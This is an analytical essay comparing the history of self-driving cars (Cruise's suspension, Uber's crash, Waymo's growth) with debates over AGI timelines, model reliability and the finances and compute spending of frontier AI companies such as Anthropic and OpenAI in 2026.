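Cruise's fines and its $8 million settlement came to about $10 million, less than the cash it used in two days in 2024. Losing its permit was far more expensive, because Cruise kept paying most of its staff for more than a year while its driverless taxis stood idle. General Motors then decided to stop the robotaxi work. Cruise had other problems, including a valuation that had been falling since 2022, but by December 2024 it also had no driverless service to show an outside investor.

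Much of this damage came from how Cruise disclosed the crash. In its suspension order, the DMV accused Cruise of leaving out the dragging, which it said put public safety at risk by making it harder to judge the cars. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The DMV also had no milder option in 2023, such as the freeway ban it later imposed on Waymo. The difference in penalties therefore exaggerates how much more serious Cruise's failure was than Waymo's.

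Uber's accident killed someone but did less immediate harm to the company's funding than Cruise's did. Arizona suspended Uber's testing and the company closed its Tempe operation, but 13 months after the crash Toyota, SoftBank and Denso paid $1 billion for a stake in the unit. They may have judged that Uber's reforms were working, or that a fatal crash during testing mattered little to a business still years from launch. Unlike Cruise, whose suspension ended a service it was already selling, Uber had no paying robotaxi passengers to lose.

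Uber's and Cruise's rivals suffered little in either case. Arizona's suspension applied only to Uber, and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise two months after the Tempe crash. After Cruise stopped, driverless mileage in California kept rising, and the CPUC recorded more than two million miles in the three months to May 2024. Waymo tripled its total driverless mileage between December 2023 and the middle of 2024 and raised $5.6 billion in October 2024.

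Smaller developers may have found it harder to raise money for a while. Funding for AV startups was low in early 2024, but investors had already been cutting back for two years, and large deals resumed by the summer. If the accident had frightened investors away from the whole industry, the effect should have lasted longer. The market leader probably gained from Cruise's suspension, since Cruise had been its only major competitor in American robotaxis.

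## Whether self-driving is a good guide to progress in general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, though some definitions add physical work or a limit on cost. People who doubt that AGI is close often point to driverless cars. Most teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while engineers have spent decades and tens of billions of dollars on cars that still can't go everywhere a teenager can. That record is a good guide to AGI only if driving is hard to automate for reasons that apply to other work too.

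### Driving as a minimum for AGI

Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI can't arrive before a car that drives itself anywhere, because a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive. He took Chris Urmson's "30 to 50 years" as the estimate for such a car and concluded that AGI must be at least as far away.

Brooks's conclusion follows only if AGI has to include driving. *AGI is easier than robotaxis* (Kokotajlo, 2023) defines AGI as a program that could replace any remote worker and outdo the best of them, and remote work doesn't include driving. Even if the definition does include driving, Brooks's argument only limits how soon machines could acquire the last human skill, and AI could take over most office work long before that.

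In a December 2023 forum post, *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, Yarrow Bouchard asked how likely it was that nobody would have a Level 5 car by 2023 if AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035. Bouchard expected machines to master driving after video games but well before everything else. Bouchard also listed reasons this might be wrong, and thought the most plausible were that driving might itself need something close to AGI and that a car can carry only a small computer. One reader replied that 12 years is a long time in AI. Twelve years before the post, researchers thought a network with 60 million parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training, was remarkably large.

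Machines have not mastered skills in the order Bouchard expected. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but nobody has yet built a Level 5 car.

### Eight decades of missed dates

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, collected 31 forecasts of self-driving cars made between 1940 and 2023. They marked 27 as too optimistic and the other four as undecided. They chose the forecasts to show how demonstrations fool forecasters, and eight of the 31 are Elon Musk's. Like Brooks's list of executives, the collection isn't a fair sample.

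"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" uses the history of self-driving cars in estimating the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. The paper splits this outcome into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% |
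| Someone finds a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
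| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Driving matters mainly to the first two steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that getting AI to do a task reliably is much harder than getting it to do the task at all, and that practice on the road is slow and expensive. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 44 million games in nine hours, but a car company needs years and billions of dollars to collect its driving data. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think many important tasks share this problem.

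But the driving evidence has little effect on their result. If the first two steps were certain, the total would rise only from 0.4% to about 1.7%, because the other eight steps do most to keep it low. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they defend their numbers. Someone could reject the comparison with driving and still get a very low estimate, or accept it and disagree with them about the cost of computing.

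The driving record counts against their estimate of the computing power AGI would need. They put the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 calculations per second, and guessed that AGI would probably need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much. A critic pointed out that driving probably uses more than 1% of the brain, which by their estimate is at least 10^18 calculations per second, while self-driving cars manage on about 10^14. The critic also asked how the slow progress of cars could show that algorithms were missing if, by the same estimates, the cars' computers were far too small to drive anyway. Sanders replied that 10^14 was at the bottom of the range their method would have given for driving, and that the cars were still much worse than people at learning new places and handling snow or crowded parking lots.

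In the same exchange, Sanders said AGI would look further away to him if by 2030 robotaxis still struggled with crowded parking lots, and much closer if they could quickly learn to drive in countries with unfamiliar signs and rules. His view wouldn't change if robotaxis were common across the United States but rare elsewhere. Waymo opened nine new areas in 2026, all of them American, so by his test its progress so far shouldn't have changed his view much.

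Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also treated investors' pessimism as evidence, arguing that nobody was better placed to judge the technology. They cited an 81% fall in the valuations of self-driving startups and a valuation of only $30 billion for Waymo. Three years later investors valued Waymo at more than four times as much, which by the same reasoning should count in favour of the technology. Funding has been such a poor guide to what the cars can do that neither the earlier pessimism nor the later rise deserves much weight.

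### Easy for people, hard for machines

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) sees the missed 2020 date for driverless cars as part of an old cycle in which breakthroughs attract bold predictions and money, then disappointment drives the money away. She quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who in 1984 imagined funding for everything connected with AI drying up after "autonomous vehicles fail to roll". AV funding did collapse in 2022, but the slump didn't spread as McDermott feared, and by 2026 AI was pushing venture funding to a record.

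Mitchell blames the cycle partly on mistaken assumptions about intelligence. One is that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. A critic she quotes compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. Another is that a program has a human skill, such as "reading comprehension", because researchers named a test after that skill. Her most relevant point for driving is that tasks people find easy can be the hardest for machines, which AI researchers call Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. People see and walk with almost no conscious effort, so they underestimate how much their brains are doing.

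The paradox makes driving a worse guide to AI's progress in other kinds of work. If perception is harder for machines than reasoning, self-driving would progress slowly even if AI were about to become excellent at mathematics. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who lost his bets on robotaxis, argued in 2023 that driving could easily be as hard as being an engineer or scientist, or harder. Developments since then fit his view better than Mitchell's wider caution. In 2021 she listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and chatbots now do it routinely.

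Recent models still show the pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models did best on mathematical and rule-following questions (98%) and worst on questions about images (83%). People showed the opposite order, scoring 76% and 84%. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of perception, mostly miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction.

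Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical questions but only 3 points on visual ones, so extra reasoning didn't help much with images. A self-driving car needs that visual skill to interpret an unfamiliar road layout.

### From a perfect demonstration to a product

Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that an early Waymo car had given him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He said he had thought the product was very close. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads as early as 1986.

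Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each nine takes about as much work as the last, although the visible improvement is smaller. He thinks his team gained two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, put the human accident rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. A car that fails once every 10 miles would need about 4.6 more nines of reliability to match that, which would take 8 to 12 years at the pace Karpathy remembers.

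Karpathy doesn't think driving is finished, because by "finished" he means self-driving cars so common that people stop getting licences. Bouchard's *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* goes further and says deployment is roughly the same as five or even ten years ago. That is wrong, because Waymo's total driverless mileage has grown about 300-fold since early 2023, though its fleet is still tiny in a country with 280 million registered vehicles.

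Christiano accepts that AI faces a large gap between "pretty good" and good enough, and expects to see it throughout machine learning. But he disputes that reliability will hold back other work as much as it held back cars. Driving is mostly easy, with rare moments when a mistake is disastrous, and he thinks few jobs are like that. Programmers, for example, can test their code and think it over before anyone uses it.

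Kokotajlo argues that most mistakes are forgivable, since a worker can apologise for an odd message or fix a typo. He writes that robotaxis would probably already exist if cars and people bounced off each other unharmed, and that there would be no chatbots if companies had to shut down any that insulted more than ten users.

Karpathy thinks software is more like driving than this suggests. A mistake in code that companies rely on could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he sees almost no limit to the possible damage. Patel added that an AI agent writes code constantly, so it would need far less than seven years to do as much work as a driver does between accidents. Both points are right about code that goes into use unchecked, but they are much weaker when engineers test it first.

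Karpathy's view of AI agents changed soon after the interview. In October 2025 he preferred to talk about a "decade of agents" instead of a year, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. By February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". This sudden change doesn't look like a slow march of nines. But the agents became useful long before they were reliable enough to work alone, so a programmer who gives them instructions in English and reviews the results is using something closer to driver assistance than to a robotaxi.

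### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a program finds a correct proof of a hard theorem in only 5% of attempts, and a proof checker rejects every wrong one, the chance of at least one correct proof in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If a car handles 99% of junctions correctly, the chance that it gets through 100 junctions without a mistake is 0.99^100, or 37%. The car is far more reliable on a single attempt, but the program is more likely to succeed over 100 because its failures, unlike the car's, can be discarded.

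This helps explain why mathematics has moved so fast. Kelly and colleagues cite a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language that checks each logical step, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Failed attempts along the way don't make the finished proofs any less correct.

Kelly and colleagues measured both kinds of success. They grouped their questions into 136 families of four close variants and gave each model six tries at every question. From the results they calculated how often a model would get at least one of 16 answers right, with four answers to each variant, and how often it would get all 16 right.

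| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. This requirement also greatly widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 points on a single try and by 29 points on all 16.

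The mistakes of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were hardly random. If each try had an independent 2.2% chance of failure, it would have been right all 16 times in only 70% of families. It did much better because it answered most questions correctly every time and a few wrongly every time. Four tries at the same question therefore raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Different companies' models also shared weak spots. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. This resembles a fleet in which every car misreads the same junction.

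The models' 86% average is short of perfect, but it doesn't show that they are worse than people. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and they gave the models no tools. They also removed questions that fewer than three of four people had solved, and even so, individual people got only 91% of the rest right. Nobody checked whether a person could answer 16 in a row correctly. A model can therefore be more accurate than a typical person and still fail in ways no person would, as Waymo's cars do.

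Consistency is also improving quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra after late July 2026, and in under four months the share of families on which its best model failed fell from 16.6% to 7.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 failed about half as often as Fable 5.1. At that rate, adding another nine would take about a year, which is faster than Karpathy remembers at Tesla. Two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the later nines may be harder to reach than the first.

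### How much computer a car can carry

Kokotajlo thinks hardware has held self-driving cars back. A developer can make a language model larger by adding processors to a data centre, but a car has to carry its computer and power it from its battery. He estimated that a model ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%. To check the range figure, a 36-watt chip uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, or about two-thirds of 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery, so a chip drawing ten times as much power would use between 6% and 7%.

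Kokotajlo estimates that about half of past progress in AI came from using more computing power. Someone replying to Bouchard's post asks readers to imagine how limited GPT-4 would be if it were only as large as GPT-2, a much earlier model. If carmakers missed out on most of this growth in computing power and model size, their slow progress is weak evidence about models that can keep growing.

Bouchard wondered why Tesla didn't fill a car's boot with processors to see whether it drove better. It's a good question, because a company could run that test without selling the car. Waymo's record suggests that a computer small enough for a car can handle most city driving, so size may matter mainly in unusual situations. Karpathy only partly accepted the point about size, because office software that serves many people will also need cheap, fast models. He agreed more readily that software spreads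 faster than physical products, since a company can copy a program without building another car.

Fast early growth can still mislead. Kokotajlo's threshold for the arrival of robotaxis was a million rides a day with nobody watching and ready to take over. A commenter pointed out that Cruise's total mileage was growing about tenfold a year and could approach a trillion miles by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo replied that robotaxis were easier than he had thought. Cruise took its cars off the road in October 2023. Waymo gives perhaps half a million rides a week, about 7% of Kokotajlo's threshold.

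### Where the experts disagree

Christiano's other objection is that specialists disagreed with his self-driving and AI forecasts in opposite directions. In 2016 the people he knew in the self-driving industry thought his forecasts were far too optimistic. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that AI as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts would exist by July 2033, and most of the AGI researchers he respected thought this was too low. He had also spent thousands of hours on AGI, far more than on self-driving cars.

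This is a real difference between the two cases, but Christiano chose which researchers to count. He said the wider machine-learning community and investors seemed to hold similar views in both cases. Bouchard stresses the much larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Sanders was working at OpenAI when he and Allyn-Feuer estimated 0.4%, although their criteria included cheap robots.

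Specialists can also have incentives to sound optimistic in public. Karpathy attributes many of the shortest AGI timelines to fundraising and attention-seeking, and AV executives made several of their boldest promises while raising money. People inside AI companies are more optimistic than the AV engineers Christiano met in 2016, but the executives who employed those engineers were optimistic too.

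### Which work resembles driving

A task resembles driving if one error can do serious harm and nobody can check the action before it takes effect. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, wants systems whose failures could endanger people to fail about once in 100 million hours, and writes that AI components alone can't currently guarantee that. At 25 miles an hour, American drivers cause a death about every 3.7 million hours, or 27 times as often. Few office jobs need reliability close to either of these rates.

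| Work | What an error can cost | Whether anyone can check first | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Wasted computing time | Yes, a program checks each step | Very little |
| Writing code that has good tests | A failed test and another attempt | Yes, before anyone uses it | Little |
| Drafting a report | Embarrassment and corrections | Yes, if someone reads it | Little |
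| Changing a live system that holds personal data | Exposure of millions of records | Partly, because tests miss security holes | Considerable |
| Sending payments or messages for a user | Losses that may be hard to reverse | Only if the agent asks first | Considerable |
| Operating robots near people | Injury or death | Rarely, because the robot must act at once | Very close, including the need for vision |

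AI has improved fastest at the kinds of work near the top of the table, so the delays in self-driving are a poor guide to progress in mathematics and much of programming. They are a better guide to progress in robots and in software agents that act without supervision.

Companies can make a task less like driving by adding a check, but they then need enough people or software to do the checking, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut. A company has the same problem if its agents write code faster than its engineers can review it. It can slow the agents down, rely on automatic tests, or accept some code without reviewing it.

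## Frontier AI spending and the forecasts built on it

AI companies already sell their models for programming and office work, and they earn far more from this than any AV company has earned from rides. They also spend far more. Five large technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, about 35 times what investors put into AVs in the record first four months of the year. Forecasters who expect AI to keep improving at its recent pace usually assume that spending will keep growing too. A bust in AI funding would therefore change forecasts of what AI will be able to do, as well as AI companies' share prices.

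### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October with results to the end of June, and added third-quarter results a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaked accounts and press reports of what it tells investors.

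| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | More than $8 billion | About $21 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $852 billion (March 2026) |
| Future spending, mostly on computing | $895 billion, under contract | $856 billion, planned |

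The 2025 figures come from Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's third-quarter loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

Both companies have also reported much larger net losses. Anthropic's was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. It had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. Most of the $104 billion therefore came from the higher valuation and used no cash. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported a net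 loss of about $38.5 billion for OpenAI in 2025, but costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.1 billion leave an operating loss of only about $21 billion.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profit in seven quarters according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

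OpenAI is much further from a profit. Its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, but its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply that revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, and that revenue covered 48% of costs, up from about 40%. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

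Anthropic could not cut its spending quickly if revenue disappointed. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company largely cannot cancel its computing contracts. Of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has promised, MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The coming year's payments are about equal to annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% from the third-quarter rate to match them, before Anthropic pays its staff.

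Anthropic has about $252 billion to draw on, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that it raised about $79.4 billion from the public, more than any company had raised in a first share sale, and another $26 billion from seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia. If Anthropic's revenue paid for everything except the contracts, and the later payments were spread evenly, this money would cover the contracts until about the spring of 2029, whereas Cruise had about seven weeks of cash at the end of 2024.

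### Where the money for data centres comes from

Companies that were rich before the AI boom pay for most of the equipment. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their spending plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta, and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and the forecast for 2026 at roughly double that.

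In the third quarter, four of the five companies on Quiroz-Gutierrez's list, all but Microsoft, spent more on equipment and buildings than their operations generated in cash. One of the four was Alphabet, Waymo's parent, so it has less spare cash than its $40.6 billion operating profit suggests. If AI disappoints, Alphabet may have less to spend on robotaxis, and AVs could go through a second bust for reasons unrelated to the cars themselves.

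Companies can cover such gaps by borrowing, but lenders have become more cautious. A chart in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows new AI-related debt worldwide falling from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few very large deals can swing a monthly total, so two months are weak evidence of a trend. A data centre executive whom Parekh quotes from the Financial Times also said it was "much harder today to finance a data centre".

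Venture capital is a smaller source. American companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion of it in the first half of 2026, about half of what the five companies plan to spend on equipment over the whole year. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because AI startups use venture money to rent data centres from the same cloud companies.

Some suppliers also finance their customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in Amazon's accounts that Amazon had put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes from 2023 to 2025 and may invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon has also agreed to a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Google is buying Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. A cloud company with a full order book may therefore be relying on customers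 it helped fund.

### How the accounts compare with those of AV companies

| | Autonomous vehicles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue as a share of costs, third quarter of 2026 | 15% at the Alphabet division containing Waymo | 97% at Anthropic, 48% at OpenAI |
| Users | Perhaps half a million Waymo rides a week | More than 11,900 customers that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year |
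| Concentration | Waymo raised 69% of AV funding from January to April 2026 | Five companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026 |
| Dependence on a few backers | Alphabet reportedly supplied $13 billion of Waymo's $16 billion round | Seven partners bought $26 billion of about $105 billion of new Anthropic shares |
| Valuation | About 85 times yearly revenue at Waymo | About 22 times yearly revenue at Anthropic |

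The clearest difference is revenue. AV investors had to wait for a finished product, while Anthropic's revenue already covered most of its costs. This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should because it leaves out AI companies with few customers. It also leaves out the scale of the losses, such as OpenAI losing about as much in one quarter as General Motors put into Cruise in eight years.

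AI funding is as concentrated as AV funding was, but the main backers would find it harder to leave. Ford stopped funding Argo AI with a single announcement, after most of the money had been spent. If investors stopped buying Anthropic's shares, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and those suppliers would already have built data centres to serve it. A fall in AI funding would therefore spread losses to cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders, whereas the AV bust mostly hurt the developers, their parent companies and a few sensor makers.

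### How spending enters capability forecasts

Forecasters often measure progress in AI by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its growth is the product of three yearly growth rates:

effective compute growth = spending growth × hardware price-performance × algorithmic progress

Suppose spending grows 2.5-fold a year, and each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power and better algorithms let the same computing power do three times as much work. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5-fold a year. A thousandfold gain takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(10.5), or about 2.9 years. If spending stays flat, effective compute grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year, and the same gain takes about 4.8 years.

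Published estimates lead to almost the same result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing power grew 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. With hardware still improving 1.4-fold a year, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year.

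The calculation above keeps algorithmic progress at the same rate when spending stops growing, which may be wrong. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so less of it could mean fewer discoveries. Whitfill and colleagues assume that, in the long run, algorithmic progress is proportional to growth in the computing power used for experiments, both measured on a logarithmic scale. With flat spending, computing power would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.1-fold, which is about 30% as fast on that scale. Algorithmic progress would then slow from 3.5-fold to about 1.5-fold a year.

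| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.2-fold a year | 10.8-fold | 2.9 years |
| Spending is flat, and algorithms improve as before | 4.9-fold | 4.3 years |
| Spending is flat, and algorithms slow in proportion | 2.0-fold | 9.7 years |

The forecast depends more on what happens to algorithms than on the flat spending itself, and economists have much better data on spending.

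A temporary bust would set back effective compute less than a permanent plateau would. Suppose AI spending halved for one year, as AV funding did in 2022 by Crunchbase's count, and then went back to growing 2.2-fold a year. Spending would then stay 4.4 times lower than without the bust. That would delay effective compute by about seven months if algorithms kept improving, and by about 14 months if algorithmic progress stopped for that year. The delay would probably be shorter, because companies would still have the chips they had already bought.

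Other estimates measure growth in computing power, which reflects both higher spending and better hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. It arrives at a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. A company can increase training compute faster than its total spending by taking computing power away from other uses, but not indefinitely.

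### Published models of a slowdown

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will pay for AI in stages, as they do for startups, and will wait to see what each increase in computing power earns before they fund the next. The wait grows as projects get bigger. A company can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost immediately. At about $3 billion, it needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build. At about $300 billion, the chip industry has to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

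Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. If the $15 billion of computing power that OpenAI probably had in 2025 grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030. The delays would push that to about 2035. Epoch AI says the effect could be smaller, partly because determined companies can build faster, as xAI did with its Colossus data centre, finished in 122 days.

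Events in 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Anthropic signed $895.4 billion of contracts without waiting for proof of returns, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom doubled its quarterly shipments of computing power for Google's AI chips between the second and third quarters. Data centre construction has been slower. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, partly because of delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

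Whitfill and colleagues went further and estimated how much a slowdown in computing power growth would delay AI capabilities. They measured capabilities by time horizon, a metric from the nonprofit evaluator METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

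In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve as researchers use more computing power for experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find. Since the time horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

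To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same algorithms at several sizes. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between computing power and time horizon was close to a straight line, with some levelling off among the largest models. They call the evidence limited.

OpenAI projects that growth in its spending will slow after about 2028. With that projection in the model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone was already further away, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

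Two of the model's inputs are in doubt. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, then put the figure at $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Because the plan changed by 43% in five months, a forecast based on it can't date a milestone to within a few years. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing power limits research more than labour does, which rules out rapid acceleration from AI doing the research itself. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. If it does, a slowdown in spending would delay progress by less than their model implies.

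Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that current trends in computing power, investment, data and energy can all continue until 2030, but names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons they might not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may cut spending sharply if AI investments fail to produce revenue, and progress would then depend much more on algorithms.

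### Extending a spending trend

Brookings expected AV investment to keep rising after 2017 because it had just risen steeply. The same reasoning would have greatly overestimated Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, and another quarter at that rate would have brought it to $28 billion. Instead, growth fell to 47% and revenue was $17 billion. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus not to expect growth to continue at past rates.

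A single quarter can also be misleadingly weak. In August, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) described a company in trouble. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the next quarter.

Capital spending can't keep doubling for long either. In Parekh's chart, AI investment is 3.6% of American GDP, compared with peaks of 2.2% for the railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms. Four more doublings would take it to 58%. Several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. That is only about a fifth more than the five companies plan to spend in 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same firms. If spending on training also grew by only a fifth a year, effective compute would grow about 5.9-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take 3.9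 years instead of 2.9.

A forecaster who extends the recent growth in computing power to 2030 is therefore assuming a faster increase than these banks expect, even without a bust. The AV record is another reason for caution, since few forecasters in 2021 expected funding to halve the next year. But AV funding later returned, so the record gives no reason to expect a permanent fall.

### Reading share prices as timelines

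An AI company's share price, like an AV company's, can move even when investors have not changed their view of when the technology will arrive. AI shares moved a great deal in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. On 30 October the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies including most big technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to worries about the cost of AI infrastructure and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares above its initial price range of $70 to $78.

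Someone who read those prices as forecasts would have thought that advanced AI had become more distant in October and closer in November. The AV record is a reason not to read prices this way, since Waymo's mileage grew quickly while funding was low.

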